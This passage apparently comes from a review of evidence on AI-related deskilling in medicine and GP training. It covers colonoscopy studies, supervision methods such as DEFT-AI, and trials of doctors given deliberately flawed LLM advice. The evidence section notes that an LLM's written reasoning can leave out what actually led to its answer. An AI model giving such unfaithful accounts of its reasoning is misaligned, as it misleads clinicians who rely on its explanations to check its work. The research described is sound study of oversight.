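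Examinations done with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that the centres had achieved before they had any AI. Randomised trials have generally found that this software raises detection, so a higher rate would be expected. The endoscopists may have become so much worse that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the endoscopists in the comparison groups had also been using it and had become worse at working without it. The data fit both explanations, and the difference could also be due to chance.

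The endoscopists may also have been rushing, since the centres were doing nearly twice as many examinations in the same time. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel.

Seasonal or other trends are hard to exclude with only three months on each side and no comparison centres that went without AI. Budzyń and colleagues reply that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in so short a time, but that is also a reason to doubt that they lost a skill they had used for decades. A change of habit seems more likely. An endoscopist used to the software marking growths may search less actively when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they had AI.

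The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, and the men's change could easily be chance. The women's patients therefore account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The two centres with the highest initial rates also fell furthest. Part of this may be regression to the mean, in which a group that does unusually well in one period, partly by luck, tends to do less well in the next. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the centres.

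If the endoscopists did miss more growths, the extra ones they missed were probably less dangerous. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost identical in the two periods, and the endoscopists found six cancers in the first and eight in the second. But these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

Published letters have disputed what the fall means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that endoscopists may redirect their attention when a tool reliably takes over part of the task. They might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that the study is hypothesis-generating and that researchers still have to find out whether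 the effect is genuine. Sánchez similarly grades the finding as a signal from a single study whose design allows other explanations.

### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their results are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

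| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. The less experienced endoscopists seemed to improve, but most of that gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for who had done each examination, because those with the lowest detection rates did few examinations in the last phase.

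Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. They suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is removed, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill.

But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. In the less experienced group, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, because the last phase came well over a year after the first.

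A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so examinations with and without it took place over the same three years. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no clear change. If using AI on some patients makes endoscopists less careful with others, detection without AI should have fallen at this centre.

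The study covered one centre and no beginners, and it wasn't randomised. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. All 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced, so the editorial is wrong to say that the fall there was greatest among less experienced endoscopists.

Together, the three studies give practices a reason to monitor how well clinicians perform without AI, but they don't establish that AI causes deskilling. If the Polish effect is real, a temporary lapse of attention is more likely to explain it than a loss of skill.

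### From colonoscopy to general practice

No published study appears to have measured how well GPs diagnose without AI before and after months of using it. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies in any specialty of doctors' unaided performance after exposure to AI, and found only the Polish one. He missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies and may have missed others, but neither of those two is about primary care.

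Colonoscopy resembles only some of a GP's work, such as examining a mole or reading an electrocardiogram, where the AI output points to something the doctor can see and look at again. Diagnosing the cause of tiredness depends on what the patient says, what the GP thinks to ask and how the problem develops over weeks. Doctors' skill at finding growths on a screen is weak evidence of how well GPs keep the abilities needed for such a diagnosis.

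The amount of exposure to AI differs too. The Polish software ran throughout each examination in which it was used, which was about half of those in the second period. A GP who sees 30 patients and asks a chatbot about two of them still diagnoses 28 without it. But those two are probably the ones she finds hardest. She could keep her skill with sore throats and lose it with unexplained weight loss, which she sees rarely and where a mistake would do more harm.

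If the Polish endoscopists had got used to waiting for the software to mark something, the finding may apply more to alerts than to diagnosis. A GP who works with prescribing warnings every day may stop looking for drug interactions herself, and miss more of them on a home visit without the software. A centre can calculate an endoscopist's detection rate within months, but general practice has no equivalent measure of diagnosis, so a decline in a GP's diagnostic skill could go unnoticed for years.

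### Students and other learners

Trainees have less knowledge to check AI against. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not begun clinical training to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

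A wrong explanation harmed these students more than a right one helped them. How much a real tool would harm them overall depends on how often it is wrong, and the researchers set the error rate in this trial in advance. The trial measured how students answered with an explanation in front of them, so researchers would need to test them again later without it to find out whether they had learned something false. Every participant was a novice, so the trial can't show how much clinical experience would have protected them.

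In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who did worst at first improved most.

The researchers conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence, because students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than those whose accuracy didn't change. But a student who changed her ranking could truthfully say that the chatbot had influenced her, whether or not the change was a good one. To test whether students can tell the difference, researchers would have to ask whether the influence had helped. It is more worrying that 26 students ended up with worse answers, but without a group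 that reconsidered the case alone, nobody can say how many would have abandoned a better answer without the chatbot.

One longer study points in the opposite direction. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 medical students through 12 months of supervised hospital placements with an AI diagnosis system. Students who took part more in AI-assisted diagnosis had larger increases in critical thinking scores. However, an editorial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, notes that these scores came from students' own survey answers. Keen students may also have used the system more and improved more for other reasons. The students also had supervision from senior clinicians, which a trainee using a chatbot alone doesn't have.

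The clearest experiment on learning comes from software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The engineers with the assistant were not significantly faster. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, they averaged 50%, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the nearest equivalent to checking an AI output.

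Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so this result runs against its commercial interest. Engineers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but this may be because the more capable engineers chose to ask questions. The experiment supports the idea that people learn less when a tool does the task for them, but it covered only one short session, so it can't show how much a GP trainee would lose over three years of seeing patients.

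The AAMC, which represents US medical schools, mentions an MIT experiment in which people showed less brain activity when writing essays with AI. This is weaker evidence, because one would expect less effort whenever a tool does part of the work. The experiment doesn't show that those people later wrote worse essays on their own.

### The case for giving up some skills

Doctors have always stopped practising skills that better tools made unnecessary, and few patients would want all those skills brought back. A GP who no longer calculates a risk score by hand has more time to discuss what it means. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation, and compare AI to calculators and autopilot. On this view, testing doctors without AI is a little like testing accountants without calculators, because what matters to the patient is how well the doctor does with the tool.

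Skills can also become outdated without anyone losing them. Germenis argues that medicine increasingly divides familiar diseases into groups defined by genes, risk or likely response to treatment. A doctor may still recognise the old disease perfectly but not know what to do for a patient in one of the new groups, and more practice at the old skill wouldn't help her.

This argument is right about risk scores, but it doesn't justify letting every skill go. A calculator is almost never wrong, whereas a clinical AI tool is wrong often enough that someone has to check it. Autopilot is also an awkward comparison, because research cited by Budzyń and his co-authors in their reply found that heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves say that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the abilities people need when automation is absent,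 degraded or misleading. If the fall in the Polish study was a real loss of skill, the doctor and the tool together were probably no better than the doctor had been alone.

AI might instead make clinicians more skilled. The most relevant evidence comes from the Kenyan clinics where Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial of AI Consult, the tool that shows a red light when an entry looks seriously wrong. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, published a separate study of 39,849 visits in 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Those figures measure performance with the AI's help, but clinicians who could see the alerts also triggered fewer red lights with their first entries as the study went on, before they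 had seen any advice about that patient.

The study reports fewer apparent errors before an alert, the opposite of what deskilling would predict. But the AI's own ratings determined which entries got a red light, so clinicians may have become better at medicine or just learned to write fuller notes that kept the light green. They also knew the tool was about to check their work, so the result doesn't show how they would do with it switched off. Employees of both organisations, which had an interest in the study's success, worked on it.

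Clinicians may have been able to learn from AI Consult because it responded to what they had already entered. They still had to reach their own decisions, and then got immediate feedback on them. A chatbot that gives the diagnosis first removes that practice. In Norway, by contrast, software that marked polyps helped less experienced endoscopists while it was on, but gave them no clear lasting benefit.

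### Skills that appraisal cannot do without

A practice can decide whether a GP can safely give up a skill by asking what else would reveal the AI tool's errors. For example, she doesn't need to remember every dose, because she can check the tool's suggestions in the formulary. But she still needs to know when to check. If she can't tell that a child's dose is ten times too high, she has to look up every dose the tool suggests.

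A GP can't give up taking histories or examining patients, because the tool depends on what she enters. If she doesn't feel the lump in a patient's abdomen, it will be missing from the AI output and from any document she could check. She also needs to recognise a seriously ill patient by sight. A triage tool may rate a feverish baby as low risk from the form the parents filled in, and a GP who sees that the baby is limp and grey has to act before there is time to look anything up.

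A GP also has to be able to think of diagnoses the AI omitted, because they won't appear on the screen. The GP with the dizzy patient will notice that the chatbot left out heart rhythm problems only if she thinks of them herself. To interpret a risk alert, she needs a rough idea of how likely the disease was before the alert. She also has to judge whether advice that is sound in general suits this patient.

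Whether a GP needs to keep other skills depends on the practice. A GP whose local hospital reads electrocardiograms within minutes may be able to rely on the hospital, but a GP on an island with a patient in chest pain may not, so she needs to keep reading them herself.

The case for giving up a skill is weaker for trainees than for their trainers. An experienced GP can safely stop working out children's doses by hand because she already knows roughly what the answer should be, but a trainee may need to work out many doses before she can recognise a tenfold error.

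## Teaching trainees to question AI outputs

Supervisors can't correct AI use they don't know about. NHS England's *Creating AI literate doctors* (2026) cites a 2025 pilot in which over 60% of GP trainees were using general-purpose AI informally, without their trainers' knowledge. The RCGP says GPs in training should not currently use generic products such as ChatGPT to generate diagnoses or interpret clinical information, so a British trainee who does has a reason not to tell their trainer.

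Educators have proposed several ways to bring this use into the open and teach trainees to question what the tools produce. Researchers have hardly begun to test whether trainees learn from these methods.

### DEFT-AI step by step

The best-known method, DEFT-AI, comes from *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It extends DEFT (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching), an older teaching sequence, by adding questions about AI and, at the end, a recommendation about the trainee's future AI use. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the article, explains that when a tool gives a judgement the user can't retrace, she can trust it only on faith. The supervisor's questions teach trainees to notice when this happens and check the judgement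 before trusting it.

The questions below suit a GP trainee. They draw on the summary, Hill's teaching slides (*Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*), and *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026), which proposes questions for supervisors to ask at each stage of AI use.

| Step | What the supervisor wants to know | What the supervisor asks or does |
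|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | What the trainee thought herself, and how she used the tool | What do you think is wrong, and what else could it be? What did you type, and what did you leave out? Did the answer change your mind? |
| Evidence | Whether she can defend the plan and knows the tool's limits | What supports this plan, and what argues against it? Did you read the sources? What would you check before acting, and where? |
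| Feedback | Whether she can see her own gaps | Where did you and the tool differ, and who was right? What would you do differently? |
| Teaching | What she needs to learn next | Explains the clinical point she missed and the point about AI she missed |
| AI recommendation | How much supervision her AI use needs | Agrees which tasks she can use the tool for alone, and which she should discuss first |

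In the first step, the trainee gives her own reasoning before saying what the AI suggested. But she has usually read the AI's answer by then, and may present its reasoning as her own without realising. Abdulnour and colleagues therefore suggest asking trainees to present some cases without using AI.

In some versions of the evidence step, the supervisor asks the trainee how she thinks the AI reached its conclusion. Neither of them can really know. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend telling the LLM to "think out loud", but Turpin and colleagues showed that an LLM's written reasoning can leave out whatever led to its answer. Hunton and colleagues suggest asking the trainee how she would know if the recommendation were wrong. That is a better question because it prompts her to consult a formulary, a guideline or the patient.

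Trainees often know the tools better than their supervisors. Abdulnour and colleagues treat this as a chance for both to learn. A supervisor who has never used the product can still ask every question in the table. Hill points out that the method needs no new curriculum or help from the IT department.

DEFT-AI is a proposal, and no published trial appears to have tested whether trainees supervised this way get better at catching errors or at reasoning on their own. Teaching bodies have started recommending it anyway, including AAAAI (2026), the US society of allergy specialists. It is still worth trying because, as Hunton and colleagues observe, a trainee who consults a chatbot instead of a colleague loses the colleague's raised eyebrow or follow-up question, and LLMs rarely challenge the user's reasoning.

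### Centaurs and cyborgs

For the final recommendation, Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish two styles of working with AI. A "centaur" gives the tool defined tasks and keeps the critical decisions. For example, a trainee decides for herself why a child has a fever and whether he can safely go home, then has the tool draft an advice sheet for his parents. A "cyborg" works with the tool throughout, prompting it and correcting and refining its output. The same trainee might go back and forth with a chatbot until a diet sheet suits a patient who works nights.

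Abdulnour and colleagues advise the centaur style for high-risk or uncertain tasks and the cyborg style for well-defined, low-risk ones. They also want trainees to be able to work without AI. In general practice, a trainee often can't tell at the start whether a patient's tiredness is a high-risk problem. Sorting by task is probably easier than sorting by patient, with every diagnosis, prescription and decision to wait treated as high-risk.

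The cyborg style is also harder to supervise, because after ten rounds of prompting the trainee may not know which ideas were hers. A summary for psychologists, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), which has the same title as the original article, warns that this style carries a high risk of deskilling. The advice on when to use each style is plausible, but neither it nor the rest of DEFT-AI has been tested for its effect on learning.

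### One supervision conversation

Mr Hughes, an invented 31-year-old patient, has migraines and wants something to prevent them. The trainee who sees him asks a guideline tool that her practice has approved. It suggests propranolol, 80 mg a day, links to the British headache guideline and adds "no contraindications identified". She brings the plan to her supervisor before issuing the prescription.

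The supervisor leaves the tool aside at first and asks the trainee what she thinks is wrong. She says the patient gets throbbing, one-sided headaches with nausea about five times a month, and they send him to a dark room. She had wondered whether too many painkillers were causing the headaches, but he takes ibuprofen only on the days of an attack. She clearly made the diagnosis herself and used the tool only for the treatment. The supervisor then asks what she typed, and she reads it out: "31-year-old man, migraine without aura, five attacks a month, otherwise well."

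The supervisor next asks what evidence supports propranolol. The trainee has opened the link, and the guideline does recommend it. When the supervisor asks who shouldn't take it, she points to the line "no contraindications identified". The supervisor asks how she would know if that line were wrong, so she looks up propranolol in the formulary and finds asthma among the contraindications. She then remembers that Mr Hughes mentioned using a blue inhaler before football, and his record confirms that he has asthma. Propranolol can narrow the airways and could set off a dangerous attack in someone with asthma.

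During feedback, the supervisor asks the trainee when she could have caught the error. She says the patient had seemed healthy, so she typed "otherwise well" without opening his record. She then took the tool's reassurance to apply to the patient, although it was based only on what she had typed. The supervisor tells her that the diagnosis was sound and that she was right to open the citation.

The supervisor has the trainee add "asthma, uses salbutamol" and ask again. This time the tool leaves out propranolol. Hunton and colleagues recommend comparing answers to different prompts about the same case. The supervisor also explains how beta blockers, the drug family that includes propranolol, affect the airways. They settle on amitriptyline, another drug in the guideline, after checking it against the formulary and the patient's record.

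The supervisor recommends that, for the next month, the trainee choose each new drug herself and check it against the formulary and the record before she opens the tool. If the tool's suggestion differs from hers, she brings the case to their next meeting. She can keep using the tool freely to write instructions for headache diaries.

A supervisor who had spotted the problem at once could have said "he's asthmatic" and saved ten minutes. The trainee would have learned that propranolol is dangerous in asthma, but perhaps not why the tool had missed the asthma. The questions might also have worked for a supervisor who had forgotten this danger, since "Who shouldn't take it?" applies to any drug. They would have failed if Mr Hughes had never mentioned the inhaler and his record had been incomplete.

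### A framework for general practice training

DEFT-AI needs a supervisor present to ask the questions, but Australia's GP trainees, called registrars, often see patients alone, sometimes in remote places. *Augmenting apprenticeship* (Tran, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2026, *Australian Journal of General Practice*) proposes a framework for them.

They suggest seven uses for generative AI. It could discuss cases with registrars, help them reflect and practise empathy, simulate patients, give individual feedback, find gaps in their knowledge, offer alternatives to their reasoning and summarise their progress over time. A registrar in a remote town could, for example, practise a difficult conversation with a simulated patient from a culture she doesn't know well.

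In education, a "more knowledgeable other" is someone who helps a learner do what she can't yet do alone. Tran and colleagues argue that AI can play this part for a registrar, but that she has to question it more than she would a human teacher, because it assembles probable text rather than verified knowledge. They add that learning takes mental effort, and that a ready answer may let her avoid it. They say she should use AI during a consultation to support her own inquiry rather than as a source of definitive knowledge, though they note that its reliability is improving.

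Their safeguards cover teaching, patient data and fairness:

- Educators who know the tools help registrars judge the outputs and fit them into their own reasoning.
- Registrars learn about the limits and biases of AI, and about consent and accountability.
- Training bodies assess tools for educational value, data storage and privacy before recommending them. One option is a "sandbox", a closed system that sends no patient details outside.
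- Registrars in poorly resourced places get the same access as others.
- Training bodies keep reviewing the rules as the tools change.

The main weakness of Tran and colleagues' framework is that its chief safeguard is an educator's oversight, but AI can help most where registrars have the least supervision. A registrar who turns to a chatbot because her supervisor is two hours away doesn't have that safeguard when she needs it. She and her supervisor could review some of her saved AI conversations at their next meeting, but she will already have treated the patients by then. Tran and colleagues call their article a discussion paper and did not test the framework on registrars.

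### When trainees should work without AI

The simplest rule is for trainees to make their own diagnosis before they consult AI. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think* describes guidance telling students to use their brain first and check AI second, then critique the output and reflect on whether it helped them learn. In support, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, cite the generation effect, the psychological finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it. The trial by Everett and colleagues measured doctors' scores on the day, not what they learned, so the rule's effect on trainees' learning with AI is untested. But trainees need to write only one line per case, which gives the supervisor something to compare with the AI output.

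Regular sessions with the AI off go further, because the trainee has to finish the job alone. Hunton and colleagues suggest a fixed proportion of cases, such as one in five, modelled on how pilots keep up their manual flying. Raka and colleagues propose that trainees write a full note without a scribe at intervals throughout training. These sessions let the supervisor see what trainees can do unaided. They also prepare trainees for patients who refuse to be recorded and for software failures.

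One in five is only an example, and both proposals still need testing. Some of the cases have to be hard, since 20 sore throats would reveal little. Working without the AI could harm a patient if the AI would have caught the trainee's mistake, so a safer version lets her check with the tool or her supervisor once she has committed to a plan.

Seeded errors, which are mistakes placed deliberately in practice material, avoid that risk. Raka and colleagues propose that trainees hold a simulated consultation with a scribe running, then correct a draft that contains planted omissions, inventions and misattributions. The errors start out obvious and become subtler, and later drafts are factually correct but emphasize the wrong things. One might give three lines to a patient's earache and mention his suicidal thoughts last, under "other". After each exercise, trainees estimate how well they did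 and compare that estimate with the errors they caught.

Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical cases. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (2025), Waldock, Lam and colleagues gave final-year students ten answers, five of them wrong, from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They asked the students to judge the answers and say which earlier training had helped. The study measured how well students judge AI outputs but did not test a way to teach that skill. Raka and colleagues' questions for future trials include whether practice on planted errors improves detection.

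If most of the practice material is wrong, trainees may learn to reject everything. The exercises therefore need plenty of correct outputs, and the supervisor should count rejecting one as a mistake.

The most restrictive choice is to delay access until the trainee has shown basic skill. *Flight rules for clinical AI* argues that access in clinical care should "perhaps" wait until then, so that AI supports a skill the trainee already has. Raka and colleagues want trainees to learn to write notes themselves before they edit a scribe's. The concern is never-skilling, which has some support from the experiment in which software engineers learned less with an AI assistant. But no trial has compared early with late access in clinical training, and Raka and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established when the switch should happen or what counts as basic skill. Monnerat's summary of the *Nature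 Medicine* article on never-skilling, *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, describes never-skilling as a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon.

A single starting date for AI access also suits general practice poorly. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician can still be a novice with a particular kind of problem. A trainee with two years on hospital wards may manage pneumonia well but know little about treating a toddler's rash. Opening up access one kind of problem at a time would make more sense, though supervisors would have more to track.

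Monnerat distinguishes AI that delivers answers from AI that asks the learner questions and gives feedback, which may support reasoning. A trainee could use AI that asks questions from her first week, while her supervisor delays access to AI that delivers answers.

### Changing assessment

A polished case report no longer shows that its author can reason, since AI may have written it. In a December 2025 editorial in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, Fares Alahdab and colleagues at the University of Missouri called for changes to assessment. They want educators to assume that learners have used AI and to grade the process as well as the finished work, according to BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking*. For a case report, that could mean asking the trainee which AI suggestions they rejected and why.

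The editorial also recommends supervised, in-person assessments without AI, especially of bedside communication, physical examination, teamwork and professional judgement. Educators might also assess the use of AI as a competency in its own right. In one proposed exercise, learners receive a mix of correct and deliberately flawed AI outputs. They accept, amend or reject each one and justify the decision from primary sources. According to ACDIS's *AI overuse undermines young doctors’ critical thinking, study finds*, the editorial also favours policies stating which uses of AI are acceptable for each task. The editorial's publisher labels it as opinion, although the ACDIS headline calls it a study, and it doesn't test any of these changes.

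In its guidance for British GP training, *Generative artificial intelligence*, RCGP tells educators to expect trainees to use generative AI in their portfolios, and doesn't require trainees to declare it. But RCGP also warns trainees that their supervisors and the annual review panel may question them about their learning logs. Questioning is probably a better safeguard than declaration. A chatbot can write a convincing reflection on a missed diagnosis, and could write a convincing account of the process behind it, but it can't answer for the trainee when her supervisor asks what the patient looked like. Tran and colleagues also favour oral and in-person assessments because they are harder to pass with AI's help.

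### Would restricting AI leave trainees unprepared?

Trainees will work with AI tools for decades, and if they are kept away from them during training, they may have to learn to use them just as their supervision ends. According to Raka and colleagues, when US hospitals adopted electronic records, medical schools largely restricted students' access, citing worries about billing, note quality and patient safety. A later review found serious gaps in training, and the American Medical Association called for structured teaching after seeing poor preparation affect first-year residents. The same thing may be happening with AI. Of the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding, only two had made AI part of the core curriculum by May 2026, and none of the curricula Raka and colleagues found addressed AI scribes.

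Restriction also takes up trainees' time. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which residents who used scribes saved 94 minutes of computer work per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all users. A tired trainee might well learn more with that time back. But they point out that no study has measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate, or whether writing fewer notes weakens trainees' reasoning.

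Others see AI itself as a teacher. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that clinicians reinforce their diagnostic reasoning each time they review an AI suggestion and confirm or override it. This depends on clinicians actually reviewing the suggestion, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that they often don't. The year-long study of 372 medical students offers slightly better support. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the link between AI use and critical thinking was weaker among students with little experience of AI, so familiarity may help, although the students rated their own critical thinking.

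Abdulnour told ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that on intensive care rounds he opens an LLM on his phone for every patient and shows the residents where it can help with the team's blind spots. A GP supervisor could do the same in a tutorial, after the trainee has given her own view. Hill warns that when supervisors don't demonstrate AI use, residents use it badly and in private. The British pilot seems to have found the same.

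These are strong arguments against a ban, but they don't count against asking trainees to think before they consult AI, planting errors in its outputs, or having trainees do one case in five without it, which all leave plenty of time with the tools. They do count against a long delay. However, a trainee can learn to use a new chatbot in days, and vendors may change it within months, whereas learning to recognise a seriously ill child takes years of seeing patients. A practice that restricts AI at the start of training should lift the restrictions well before the end, while someone can still watch how the trainee uses it.

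## Training and screen design for qualified clinicians

Qualified GPs have no supervisor to check what they ask a chatbot, so any help has to come from courses, software or the way the practice organises their day. Much of the evidence on courses and software comes from three randomised trials by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan. The trials used vignettes (written patient cases), and every participating doctor had already taken a course on AI.

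### Trained doctors with and without an LLM

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that randomly assigned 60 licensed physicians to work through up to six vignettes in 75 minutes, with or without GPT-4o. The comparison group could use any resource except LLMs. A registry entry for the trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives PubMed and Google without AI Overviews as examples.

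Before the trial, all the doctors learned how to use ChatGPT, write prompts and evaluate the answers. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, the trial registration by Akhtar (2025), required at least ten hours of this training. According to LUMS, the actual course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong.

Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. After adjustment the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

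That is a large benefit from having an LLM, but it doesn't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. The Lahore course may well have helped, but a comparison with US physicians can't establish that. Those studied by Goh and colleagues had no such training and hardly benefited from GPT-4, but they already scored 74% without it, so they had far less to gain.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, but the doctors did better than it in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A course for GPs should use cases like these, because they are where a doctor's check is most likely to improve the answer.

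### Trained doctors given flawed advice

The team then tested how trained doctors respond to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each doctor had six vignettes and could choose whether to look at GPT-4o's recommendation for each one. Half of the doctors were offered the original recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers intended the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

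Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed set of advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read a wrong recommendation.

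Twenty hours of training therefore didn't fully protect these doctors. If they had spotted and corrected every error, they would have scored about as well as the doctors given sound advice. The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but some of it may have arisen because doctors who discarded a wrong recommendation had to find the answer themselves, while the other group had good advice to use. In the earlier trial, similar doctors without an LLM scored only 42.6%. A comparison group with no AI would have separated the harm of being misled from the loss of useful help.

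The trial doesn't show that the course failed either. It had no untrained group, so we don't know how many points doctors would have lost without the course. If untrained doctors had lost 25 points when faced with the same errors, the course would have prevented nearly half of the loss. If they had also lost 14 points, it would have prevented none, and if they had lost only eight, it might have made doctors too trusting.

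Other sources leave open whether training reduces automation bias. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites earlier work for the view that training does not reliably eliminate the bias, but it may still reduce it. Hayden and colleagues tested medical students who had first had a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, and the chatbot still led some of them to a worse answer. The study had no group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture helped.

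### A traffic light for AI advice

The Lahore team changed the screen design in its most recent trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

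The control group saw the recommendations alone. When doctors in the other group opened the panel, they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and below it a coloured light and a numeric rating for that recommendation. The light applied to the AI's advice, whereas the lights in the Kenyan clinics applied to what the clinician had entered.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how the light's colour will be set. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also produces the recommendation) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, green if it is 100%, and orange otherwise.

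The table shows how this works if ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%, a figure invented for the example:

| Confidence ratings | Mean | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 60% | 87% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 99% | 99.7% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

An orange light can mean that all three models' confidence ratings are nearly at the maximum or that one of them is low. A screen that also showed the lowest rating would let the doctor tell these cases apart.

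The red threshold is questionable too. It is based on the model's test accuracy, the share of questions it got right, but is applied to confidence ratings, which are the model's own estimates about single cases and can be high when it is wrong. The threshold also rises with test accuracy, so if a better version scored 97% and the ratings stayed the same, more of its advice would turn red even though less of it was wrong.

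Doctors who saw the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. It also can't be compared with the 14 points that doctors lost in the flawed-advice trial, because the two trials were marked differently. A copy of the registration on Syfrah (2026) gives up to 18 marks for the top diagnosis in each case, while the registration of the flawed-advice trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives at most two.

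### What the 7.6 points can and can't tell a practice

Everyone in the trial saw either both the accuracy figure and the light or neither, so their effects can't be separated. The figure might have produced the whole effect by reminding doctors that ChatGPT makes mistakes. If so, a software supplier could get the same benefit from one line of text, without having three models rate every answer. The light might instead have drawn doctors' attention to the flawed cases. To find out, researchers would need two more groups, one with only the figure and one with only the light.

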